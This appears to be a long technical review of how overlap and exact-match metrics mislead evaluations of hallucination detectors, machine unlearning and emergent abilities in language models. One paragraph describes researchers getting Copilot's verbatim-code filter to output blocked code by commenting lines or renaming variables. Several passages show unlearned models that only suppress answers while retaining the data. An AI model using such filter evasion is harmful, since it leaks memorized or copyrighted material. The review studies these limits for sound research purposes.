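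The last row is the most worrying for anyone comparing models with people. The person answered 94% of the questions truthfully, but ROUGE-1's labels differed from the human labels on 28.3% of the answers. Since only 6% of the answers were false, ROUGE-1 must have marked true answers as false on at least 22% of the questions. It would have put the person's truthfulness between 66% and 78%.

The trained judge did much better, although the test was favorable. Lin and colleagues trained it without answers from the model family they were testing, but on the same questions. Its accuracy therefore shows that it can judge new answers to familiar questions, but is only weak evidence of how well it would handle new questions.

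Overlap scores are still easy to use as truth labels. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with more than 30 methods for predicting whether a model's output is true. To evaluate these methods, a user can label answers with ROUGE, BLEU, exact match or a model judge.

### Re-evaluating hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be false, usually based on signs that the model is uncertain. To test a detector, researchers have a model answer questions, label the answers by comparing them with references, and compute the detector's AUROC from those labels. If the labels come from ROUGE-L, a high AUROC shows that the detector can predict which answers have low overlap with the reference, but those answers may not be false.

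*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much this matters. The researchers told two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions as briefly as possible. They used 3,610 questions from Google searches (NQ-Open), 3,842 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,150 questions from the reading test SQuAD. They then labelled every answer by two methods. The first labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. In the second, GPT-4o-mini was given the question, the reference and the answer, and labelled the answer correct, incorrect or a refusal.

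Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The table below gives each method's precision and recall in flagging the answers they judged wrong.

| Source of the labels | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| Model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The agreement figures match Cohen's kappa, which puts ROUGE-L close to chance. All the figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinations, of which each method caught 67. ROUGE-L also flagged 100 correct answers, and the judge flagged 24. (One passage of the paper credits ROUGE with high precision, but the table and the abstract agree that precision is its weakness.)

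The researchers deliberately included cases on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for answers in general. But the complete data point in the same direction, with ROUGE-L accepting 7.8% of Mistral's answers to the NQ-Open questions and the judge accepting 39.0%.

The next table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over the three question sets. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned its own answer a lower probability. Semantic entropy has the model answer the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. If p is the probability of each group, the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is high when the answers contradict one another. Length-normalized entropy measures average uncertainty per token without grouping answers. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how varied the model's internal activations are. The detector in the last row is the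 length of the answer, with longer answers counting as more suspicious.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
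| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The paper's headline figure is a "45.9%" drop in AUROC, for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the researchers divided the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives a drop of about 31%. Neither percentage is ideal, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's margin above that level fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent skill.

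With Llama, however, perplexity and both kinds of entropy scored slightly higher on average with the judge's labels, and semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on the trivia questions. Semantic entropy was also the best of the six detectors for both models with the judge's labels, although it had not been the best for either with ROUGE-L.

Choosing a detector by its ROUGE-based score could therefore misdirect research. *The Illusion of Progress* adapted eRank for this task, and the method looked promising until the paper changed the labels. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which also builds a detector on effective rank, labels answers with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.5. With a one-word reference, that cut-off labels any answer longer than three words a hallucination.

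Scores on the two kinds of label were closer when the prompt included five examples of questions with very short answers, such as "Paris" and "Cheetah". With Llama, perplexity then scored 0.783 on ROUGE-L labels and 0.784 on the judge's. With Mistral, semantic entropy scored 0.750 on ROUGE-L labels and 0.732 on the judge's, though Eigenscore still fell from 0.760 to 0.694. The examples led the models to write answers in the same form as the references, which ROUGE-L needs but chatbot users have no reason to ask for.

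### Answer length

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length beat all six detectors for both models because the labels largely reflected length. A long answer cannot overlap much with a one-word reference. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when wrong labels distort a comparison of detectors. If the errors have nothing to do with a detector's scores, they add noise and pull its AUROC towards 0.5, but they favor no detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for this case. If each label is wrong with probability p, a true AUROC of A becomes

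A · (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels wrong, for example, 0.80 becomes 0.74. The formula holds if true and false answers are equally common.

A metric's errors do more harm when they depend on something the detector also responds to. Several detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which multiplies together one factor below 1 for each token, so longer answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L also marks longer answers as false, so the detector seems to find hallucinations when both are responding to length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation between answer length and Eigenscore was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For semantic entropy it was 0.44 and 0.63.

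Length may still carry some information about whether an answer is true. The models' answers that the judge labeled false tended to be longer than those it labeled true. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten Mistral answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on these labels, higher than Eigenscore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635), and close to semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the variation in length between answers scored 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity. Length rivaled most of the complex detectors, but on average it never beat the best one.

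Length did less well as a detector in other studies. In experiments by Santilli and colleagues with four models and four question sets, it was competitive with real detectors on overlap-based labels but came last on labels from model judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several judges and found answer length among the top three of 14 methods in 31% of cases, compared with the 21% expected by chance. A new detector should have to beat length, but length is probably a weak detector outside a few combinations of model and prompt.

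*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a simple method to rule out answer length as the explanation for its detector's high scores. It compares answers only with others of similar length. When the answers were divided into quarters by length, the detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. It was 0.865 in the longest tenth, which contained only 31 answers.

### The case for word matching

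A looser form of matching works much better than ROUGE-L's F1 score. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked whether a reference answer appeared anywhere in a language model's output and ignored the rest. For four systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, this test agreed with human judgments on 80% to 92% of answers. On the Google questions, it did better than a GPT-3.5 judge for three of the four systems. With Bing Chat's long answers, the test agreed with people 82% of the time and the judge only 70%. Today's judges are far stronger than GPT-3.5, but the result shows that much of ROUGE-L's poor performance comes from its penalty for extra words.

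The containment test mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, for instance when a date is written in a different order from the reference. On the Google questions, it put GPT-3.5's accuracy at 50.7%, while human judges put it at 65.5%. This bias matters less when the aim is to rank systems. On trivia questions, the test and the human judges ranked five systems in the same order.

The test also depends on the model giving a single answer. A model that listed several cities would pass whenever one of them was right. Santilli and colleagues warn of the same problem with the recall version of ROUGE-L, a closely related metric.

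Even with the best cut-off, the F1 version agrees only modestly with human judgement. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 900 answers by three small models and searched for the cut-off that agreed best with them. The best values were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 of earlier papers, and so low that an answer passes if it shares almost anything with the reference. On answers not used to choose the cut-off, the kappas were 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.81 between two people.

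This time, most of the errors were missed hallucinations. For Mistral, ROUGE-L missed 81 of the 153 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 12 true answers. No cut-off avoids both kinds of error, because a high one rejects true answers that add detail and a low one accepts false answers that repeat some of the right words.

Valjakka and colleagues trace the problem to two meanings of "hallucination". The word can mean that an answer contains something the reference does not support, which makes it unfaithful, or that the answer is factually wrong. Faithfulness is often what matters in summaries of a document, but it is the wrong standard for general knowledge questions, because a true detail counts against the answer if it is missing from a one-word reference.

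Replacing ROUGE-L with a model judge does not settle whether the labels measure factual correctness or likeness to the reference. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to treat anything unsupported by the reference as a hallucination, its kappa with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31, lower than ROUGE-L's. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with both prompts, so the judge's strength cannot be the whole explanation.

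Refusals raise a similar problem. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. A detector that only recognized refusals would get credit for finding hallucinations there.

### Can hallucinations be detected?

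The re-evaluations undermine many published AUROCs, but not the claim that hallucinations leave detectable signs. Semantic entropy kept an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76 on the judge's labels, well above guessing. Its reputation doesn't depend on ROUGE either. Valjakka and colleagues note that a 2024 *Nature* paper on the method labelled short answers with GPT-4 and checked the claims in generated biographies by hand. Still, an AUROC of 0.76 means that about one pair in four is in the wrong order, which is too many for a system that decides whether a medical answer is safe to show.

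Researchers have begun to change how they produce their labels. *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and uses GPT-4o instead, and *CHORD* (2026) uses a model judge because of the re-evaluations of ROUGE-L.

Better labels do not help if the test reveals the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 hallucination detection methods on six data sets, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a program that only compared the texts of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that reads the model's activations scored 0.96 on the same data set, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

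On HaluBench, where models also answered freely, most established detectors scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Classifiers trained on the activations of answers already labelled true or false did best, at around 0.91. Comparing texts alone still gave 0.77, so some of the classifiers' success may reflect wording.

Uncertainty can only reveal errors the model is uncertain about. Ielanskyi and colleagues call these confabulations and treat them as one subset of hallucinations. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are a different kind of error, because a model may have learned them from many people who stated them confidently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used TruthfulQA to test a detector based on how much a model's repeated answers vary. Its AUROC was 0.27, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the answers varied less when they repeated a myth than when they were true.

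## Lack of overlap as proof of forgetting

If a model repeats a long passage from its training data, it has almost certainly retained that passage in some form, because a hundred-word match is very unlikely to occur by chance. Overlap scores are therefore useful to researchers who study privacy and copyright. But researchers make a mistake when they treat low overlap as a sign that the model no longer retains the text, because a model can also score low when it paraphrases the text, refuses to answer or produces gibberish.

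A high overlap score is stronger evidence that a model has retained a text than a low score is that it has not. Suppose, for illustration, that models that have retained a text get a high score in 40% of trials, and models that never saw it do so in 5%. A high score then multiplies the odds that a model has the text by 40/5 = 8, while a low score multiplies the odds that it does not by only 95/60, or about 1.6.

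Reading too much into a low overlap score makes a good translation system look bad, but in privacy work it makes a risky system look safe.

### Exact copies and near-copies

Early studies of memorization mostly counted verbatim memorization, where a model's output exactly matches a string in its training data. Some companies built defenses on the same definition. For example, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option that blocks a suggestion if about 150 characters of it match public code. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter to see what would still get through.

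The filter checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of a set length that occurs in the training data, the program picks another token. Searching 800 gigabytes of training text at every step would be too slow, so the filter uses a 1.6-gigabyte index of the sequences that occur more than once. The filter sometimes blocks a harmless sequence but never lets an indexed one through.

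When the models could not copy text exactly, they produced near-copies with misspelled words, changed punctuation or "&" in place of "and". Copilot's own filter was also easy to evade. Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake when given its opening lines, but it did when the researchers put a comment sign in front of each line or gave the variables French names.

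To count near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues compared each output with the true continuation of the training text. They used BLEU and a similarity score based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. When they counted any output with a BLEU above 0.75 as memorized, they found up to twice as many cases as exact matching had in the same kind of experiment without a filter.

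BLEU helped expose the problem because the researchers relied on high scores. They chose the threshold for a high score by looking at examples, and they warn that it may both overcount and undercount copies. For instance, code with translated variable names can effectively be a copy and still be many edits away from the original.

### Unlearning and its benchmarks

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A person may request this under the European Union's right to be forgotten, or a publisher may demand it in a copyright dispute. Retraining the model without the data would work but is usually too expensive, so developers adjust the finished model instead. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten (the forget set), which makes the model less likely to produce those texts. Other methods train the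 model to answer "I don't know" to questions about that data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give a formal definition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, Θ′ the model after unlearning and Θ(D∖F) a model retrained without F. Unlearning succeeds if

distance(Θ′, Θ(D∖F)) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance. The distance can compare either the models' internal parameters or their behavior. The target is therefore the retrained model and not silence. If a fact in the forget set also appears elsewhere in the training data, a properly unlearned model should still know it.

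TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, makes the comparison practical by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train one model on all the authors and another, called the retain model, on all but 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They then apply an unlearning method to the first model and compare the result with the second.

TOFU's main score doesn't use word overlap. For each question q, it compares the probabilities of several wrong answers with that of a correct one:

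truth ratio = average over wrong answers w of [p(w | q)^(1/|w|) / p(c | q)^(1/|c|)]

Here c is a paraphrase of the correct answer and |c| is its length in tokens. A model that knows the fact tends to have a low ratio. A statistical test checks whether the ratios of the unlearned model and the retain model could come from the same distribution. "Forget quality" is the p-value of this test, and higher is better.

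A high p-value, however, only means that the test found no difference, and a difference is harder to detect with only 40 questions, as in the 1% version of TOFU. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unlearning method NPO had an average p-value of 0.81 on the 1% version, 0.24 on the 5% version and 0.00 on the 10% version. The paper treats larger forget sets as a harder task, which is plausible, but the test also becomes more sensitive as the number of questions grows.

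Researchers also use ROUGE-L on TOFU, both for answers the model should forget and for answers it should keep. MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, uses ROUGE-L for two of its six criteria, verbatim memorization and knowledge memorization. For both, a lower score on the forget set counts as better. MUSE includes a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point out that these two criteria do not require the unlearned model to match it. They also report that several later studies use TOFU without the retain model and only check whether the model still reproduces the answers. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the average ROUGE-L score on the target data as its "forget rate".

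One of the TOFU questions printed in *TULIP* asks for the full name of an author born in Tokyo on May 30, 1952. The 29-word training answer begins "The illustrious author, born on 05/30/1952, is named Takashi Nakamura" and then explains the name. The retain model, trained without this author's data, gave an invented name, Hiroshi Saito. The table compares the retain model's answer with four constructed ones.

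| Answer | Gives away the name | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training answer, word for word | Yes | 29 words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The training answer with "Hiroshi Saito" as the name | No | 27 words | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| The retain model's 18-word answer | No | 4 words | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| "Nakamura, first name Takashi" | Yes | 2 words | 0.07 | 0.12 |
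| "I don't know" | No | 0 words | 0 | 0 |

If lower is better, the short answer that leaks the name beats the answer of a model that never knew it.

The second row, like the Sydney answer, gets a high score despite a wrong fact. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which ROUGE-L wrongly suggested that an unlearned model had not forgotten. Much of a TOFU answer is ordinary phrasing that any model can guess. Given the beginning of each answer in the forget set, a retain model tested by Kim and colleagues predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time.

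Paraphrasing alone can greatly lower overlap. *SAUL* (2026) tested whether unlearning holds up when users reword a question, using 1,017 machine-written paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning of TOFU questions. The paraphrases averaged 0.499 on ROUGE-L and 0.205 on BLEU against the originals. Low scores were desirable for this test because they showed that the wording had changed.

### Testing the metrics

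*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 unlearning metrics on models whose training history the researchers knew. They used the TOFU benchmark and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and released more than 450 trained models.

The first test measured faithfulness, which is how well a metric separates models that have the target knowledge from models that do not. It used 30 models trained on the facts in the forget set, in forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 models trained on similar material without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is its AUROC in distinguishing the two groups.

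They also measured robustness, which is whether a verdict of "forgotten" survives later changes to the model. One change was quantization, which stores the model's parameters with less precision to save memory. Quantization adds no information, so a forgotten fact should not come back. The other was relearning, in which the researchers briefly trained both the unlearned model and the retain model on the forget set. If neither model has the knowledge, they should learn at a similar pace. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it probably still had some of it. The relearning score is

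R = min(gain of the retain model / gain of the unlearned model, 1)

The researchers calculated robustness only on models that the metric had classed as unlearned and that had kept at least 80% of their general usefulness. A low R therefore suggests that the metric classed models as unlearned too early. The researchers combined the two robustness scores using a harmonic mean, then combined the result with faithfulness in the same way, because a harmonic mean stays low if any component is low.

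In May 2026, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the test to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They also changed the robustness formulas. Quantization can damage a model's writing, which lowers its ROUGE score even if its knowledge is intact, and the older formula penalized only increases. The new ones penalize changes in both directions:

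Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

R = 1 − |Δu − Δr| / (|Δu| + |Δr|)

Here m and m′ are the scores before and after quantization, and Δu and Δr are the changes in the unlearned and retain models' scores after relearning. The table shows results from both studies.

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Relearning, 2025 | Overall, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Relearning, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
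| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.891 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.947 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.722 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| ROUGE with paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.832 | 0.064 | 0.209 |

ROUGE was moderately good at telling trained from untrained models and had little trouble with quantization, scoring 0.93 in both studies. It was weak on relearning because, as Lee and colleagues explain, the unlearned models still had knowledge that let them recover answers far faster than the retain model could learn them.

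If this explanation is right, the new formula does not account for ROUGE's lower relearning score in 2026. When the retain model gains half as much as the unlearned one, the new formula gives 0.67, which is more lenient than the old formula's 0.5. The drop from 0.48 to 0.203 would have to come from differences in the models or the relearning procedure, so the two studies' overall scores are not on a common scale. Within each study, though, extraction strength scored well above ROUGE.

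Extraction strength also depends on exact wording. It measures how much of the training answer a researcher has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. A model that needs less of the answer has retained more of it. Supplying part of the answer probably helps with refusals, because a model that would normally open with "I don't know" has to continue from the middle of the answer instead.

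The faithfulness test is easy for ROUGE because the 30 models that had the knowledge learned it in the ordinary way and were not then trained to avoid the answers. Low overlap is least reliable as evidence of forgetting in models that have had such training, and only the robustness tests include them.

### A study in which BLEU came first

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported very different results after comparing 13 metrics on a model that takes images as well as text. BLEU came first with an overall score of 0.950 and ROUGE-L second with 0.921. Their relearning scores were 0.988 and 0.964.

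Part of the difference may come from the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues used one-sided formulas like those of 2025 but first turned each metric into a forgetting score, where higher means more forgotten. Suppose this score is 1 minus the overlap, and quantization doubles a model's overlap from 0.10 to 0.20. The forgetting score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.89, where 1 would mean no change. Dividing the overlap scores would give 0.5. A metric that stays close to zero, as BLEU often does, can therefore look very stable.

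The model may also have had little to forget. In the study's comparison of unlearning methods on the same benchmark, the model trained on the forget set had a ROUGE-L score of 0.242 on that set, and the retain model scored 0.207. On fill-in-the-blank questions, their accuracies were 13.5% and 12.5%. If the original model learned little from the forget set, little knowledge would remain after unlearning, and the unlearned and retain models would relearn at a similar pace. This cannot be the whole explanation, since one of the other metrics scored only 0.297 on relearning in the same study.

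The order of the top two metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L, is also uncertain. The faithfulness test used six training sets and five learning rates, which gives 15 models with the knowledge and 15 without, or 225 pairs. The metrics' AUROCs were 0.910 and 0.870, a difference of nine pairs.

Chen and colleagues caution that the success of overlap metrics may depend on how closely a model's wording follows the reference. Their result is good evidence that overlap can distinguish trained from untrained models when the trained ones answer in the words they learned, but much weaker evidence that a low score means a model has forgotten.

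### Gibberish and refusals

In the same study, a model produced gibberish after gradient ascent, and the metrics counted it as forgetting. The model's ROUGE-L score on the forget set was 0.003, far below the retain model's 0.207. Its overall forgetting score was 0.774, the second best of ten methods and higher than the retain model's 0.696. But its score for general usefulness had fallen to 0.066. In four pairs of examples, its output never included the right answer, whether it was supposed to forget the fact or keep it, and was often repetitive.

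*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a score from a gibberish classifier alongside ROUGE-L and BLEU. The classifier should detect garbled text, but it would not flag a refusal, because a refusal is fluent.

Lee and colleagues tested whether models that refuse to answer still contain the knowledge. They copied the internal activations of an unlearned model into the original model, which still had the facts, and measured how much this hurt the original model's ability to predict the answer. On their scale, 0 means that the knowledge is intact and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain model. One model trained to say "I don't know" averaged 0.076 over 361 examples, with 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but only 0.025 on people's names. Lee and colleagues devised the scale themselves and tested it only on TOFU, but the result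 suggests that this model still contained nearly all the information it no longer gave in its answers.

Yoon and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call unlearning is really suppression. A blanket refusal can drive ROUGE towards zero, while a model retrained without the data to be forgotten would still give some partly correct or sensible answers and score above zero. Judging unlearning by low overlap therefore favours methods that block answers over methods that try to match the retrained model.

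A model can also learn more from the data than the answers. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model could refuse every question in that data set and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it.

Users may only care whether a system reveals the information. Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing this is often enough, but they want developers to call it suppression and evaluate it as such. Low overlap on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence even of suppression. Dorna and colleagues cite a study in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models up to tenfold.

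Another objection is that nobody can retrain a very large model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute, such as a version saved before training on the disputed data, and stating what it is. They would keep ROUGE but stop treating a low score as sufficient proof of forgetting. In the Tokyo example, their approach would change the recall target from 0 to 0.14. That would remove the reward for refusing, but an answer that leaked the name could still reach 0.14 with a few extra words.

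Other researchers have replaced overlap with a model judge. Rezaei and colleagues show GPT-4o the unlearned model's answer and ask whether it is closest in meaning to the training answer, the retain model's answer or one of several wrong answers. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) has a judge grade the model's answers to several paraphrases of each question and counts only the worst result. Using the worst result suits privacy better than using an average because one successful question is enough for a leak, but the test still covers only the paraphrases that somebody tried.

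### Overlap as a measure of what a model kept

An unlearning method should also leave the rest of a model's knowledge intact. To measure this, Kim and colleagues prefer ROUGE-L to TOFU's original usefulness score, which is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE-L recall and the truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts. Unlearning disturbs the probabilities, which can raise the score even when the model's answers have not improved or have become worse. In one case they cite, a model's score rose from 0.627 before unlearning to 0.690 afterwards, although unlearning is only supposed to remove information.

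They therefore use only the average ROUGE-L recall on the three sets of questions, because it depends on what the model writes. This relies on the stronger inference, that high overlap means the model has retained the knowledge. If the model gives a correct answer in new words, the score makes the unlearning method look more harmful than it is, which is the safer mistake. The score can still be too high, as it would be for the Tokyo answer with the wrong name.

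## All-or-nothing scores and sudden abilities

Overlap scores give partial credit, so an answer with one wrong word loses only a little. Many other tests count an answer as either right or wrong. The difference matters when researchers plot scores against model size to see how ability grows. Equal steps in the score may not reflect equal steps in ability, so a sudden jump in the score does not necessarily show that the model's ability grew suddenly.

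### Exact match

Exact match, the usual all-or-nothing score, comes from question answering. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia passages and highlight each answer in the passage. Exact match is the percentage of a system's answers that are identical to one of the human answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

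Exact match suited SQuAD because every answer had to be a stretch of the passage, which left little freedom in wording. Even so, when Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was only 77.0%, while an F1 score based on shared words was 86.8%. Most mismatches were over inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

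BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, uses exact match for tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, and BLEU for turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Many of its multiple-choice tasks score a model 1 if it assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

### Abilities that appear without warning

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Scores for such an ability stay near the level of guessing as models grow, then rise well above it. The paper collected dozens of examples, many from tests whose prompts include a few solved problems.

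| Task | Model family | Parameters when the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion |

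Researchers could already predict a model's training loss, the logarithm of its perplexity on the training text, using scaling laws. These formulas relate loss to model size, data and computing power, and had held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they did not predict when a model would become able to do a particular task. GPT-3 failed at the Word in Context benchmark, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested trying another. PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters, later succeeded without that change.

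If useful abilities can appear suddenly, dangerous ones might too. Wei and colleagues mention backdoors, inadvertent deception and producing harmful content as risks that might exist only in future models. A developer could test a small model, find it harmless, and then train a much larger one with no warning that it would be dangerous.

### The metric as the cause

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows:

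loss = (N/c)^α, where c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting one token right then rises smoothly too:

p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that exact match requires all of them to be right. If errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

exact match ≈ p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is much less sensitive to length:

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

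| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from the first row to the second removes three mistakes per answer but adds only 11 points to exact match. Going from the third to the fourth removes less than one mistake and adds about 55 points.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At p = 0.5, the model gets about one answer in 1,024 completely right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

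Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. If a model tends to get answers either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match will be higher than p^L and will rise less abruptly. Multiple-choice grading also creates jumps. With two options, the score on a question stays at zero as the model's probability for the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.49, then jumps to full marks when it rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

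"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden. It used four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. With exact match, the ability to produce correct four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, showed gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match, and scores fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

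They also examined the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had identified in BIG-bench. These appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because metrics that many tasks use will also account for many of the claimed abilities.

Rescoring the same models is a better test. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from multiple-choice grading to the Brier score on tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right one.

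Finally, the researchers deliberately created sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. The squared error of small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs fell steadily as the networks got larger. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row had a similar effect.

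Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric explained the sudden gains and judged that explanation incomplete. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models even while scores stayed flat, which fits the later argument. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at the model size where scores began to rise sharply.

On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained when they replaced exact match with BLEU, ROUGE or BLEURT, which give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BLEU and a version of ROUGE-L are also sharp metrics. For instance, a perfect three-word answer can get a BLEU score of 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. They support their claim with simulations, but these do not cover BLEURT.

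### Thresholds that remain

People sometimes care about exact success. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a cyberattack that needs ten correct steps may fail after one mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The mathematics gives little reason for that, because the danger can grow quickly even if accuracy on each step rises smoothly. If a dangerous task takes ten steps and a model independently gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p^10.

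Some thresholds also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss because size can be misleading. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, had outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 data sets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

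On eight of the data sets, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

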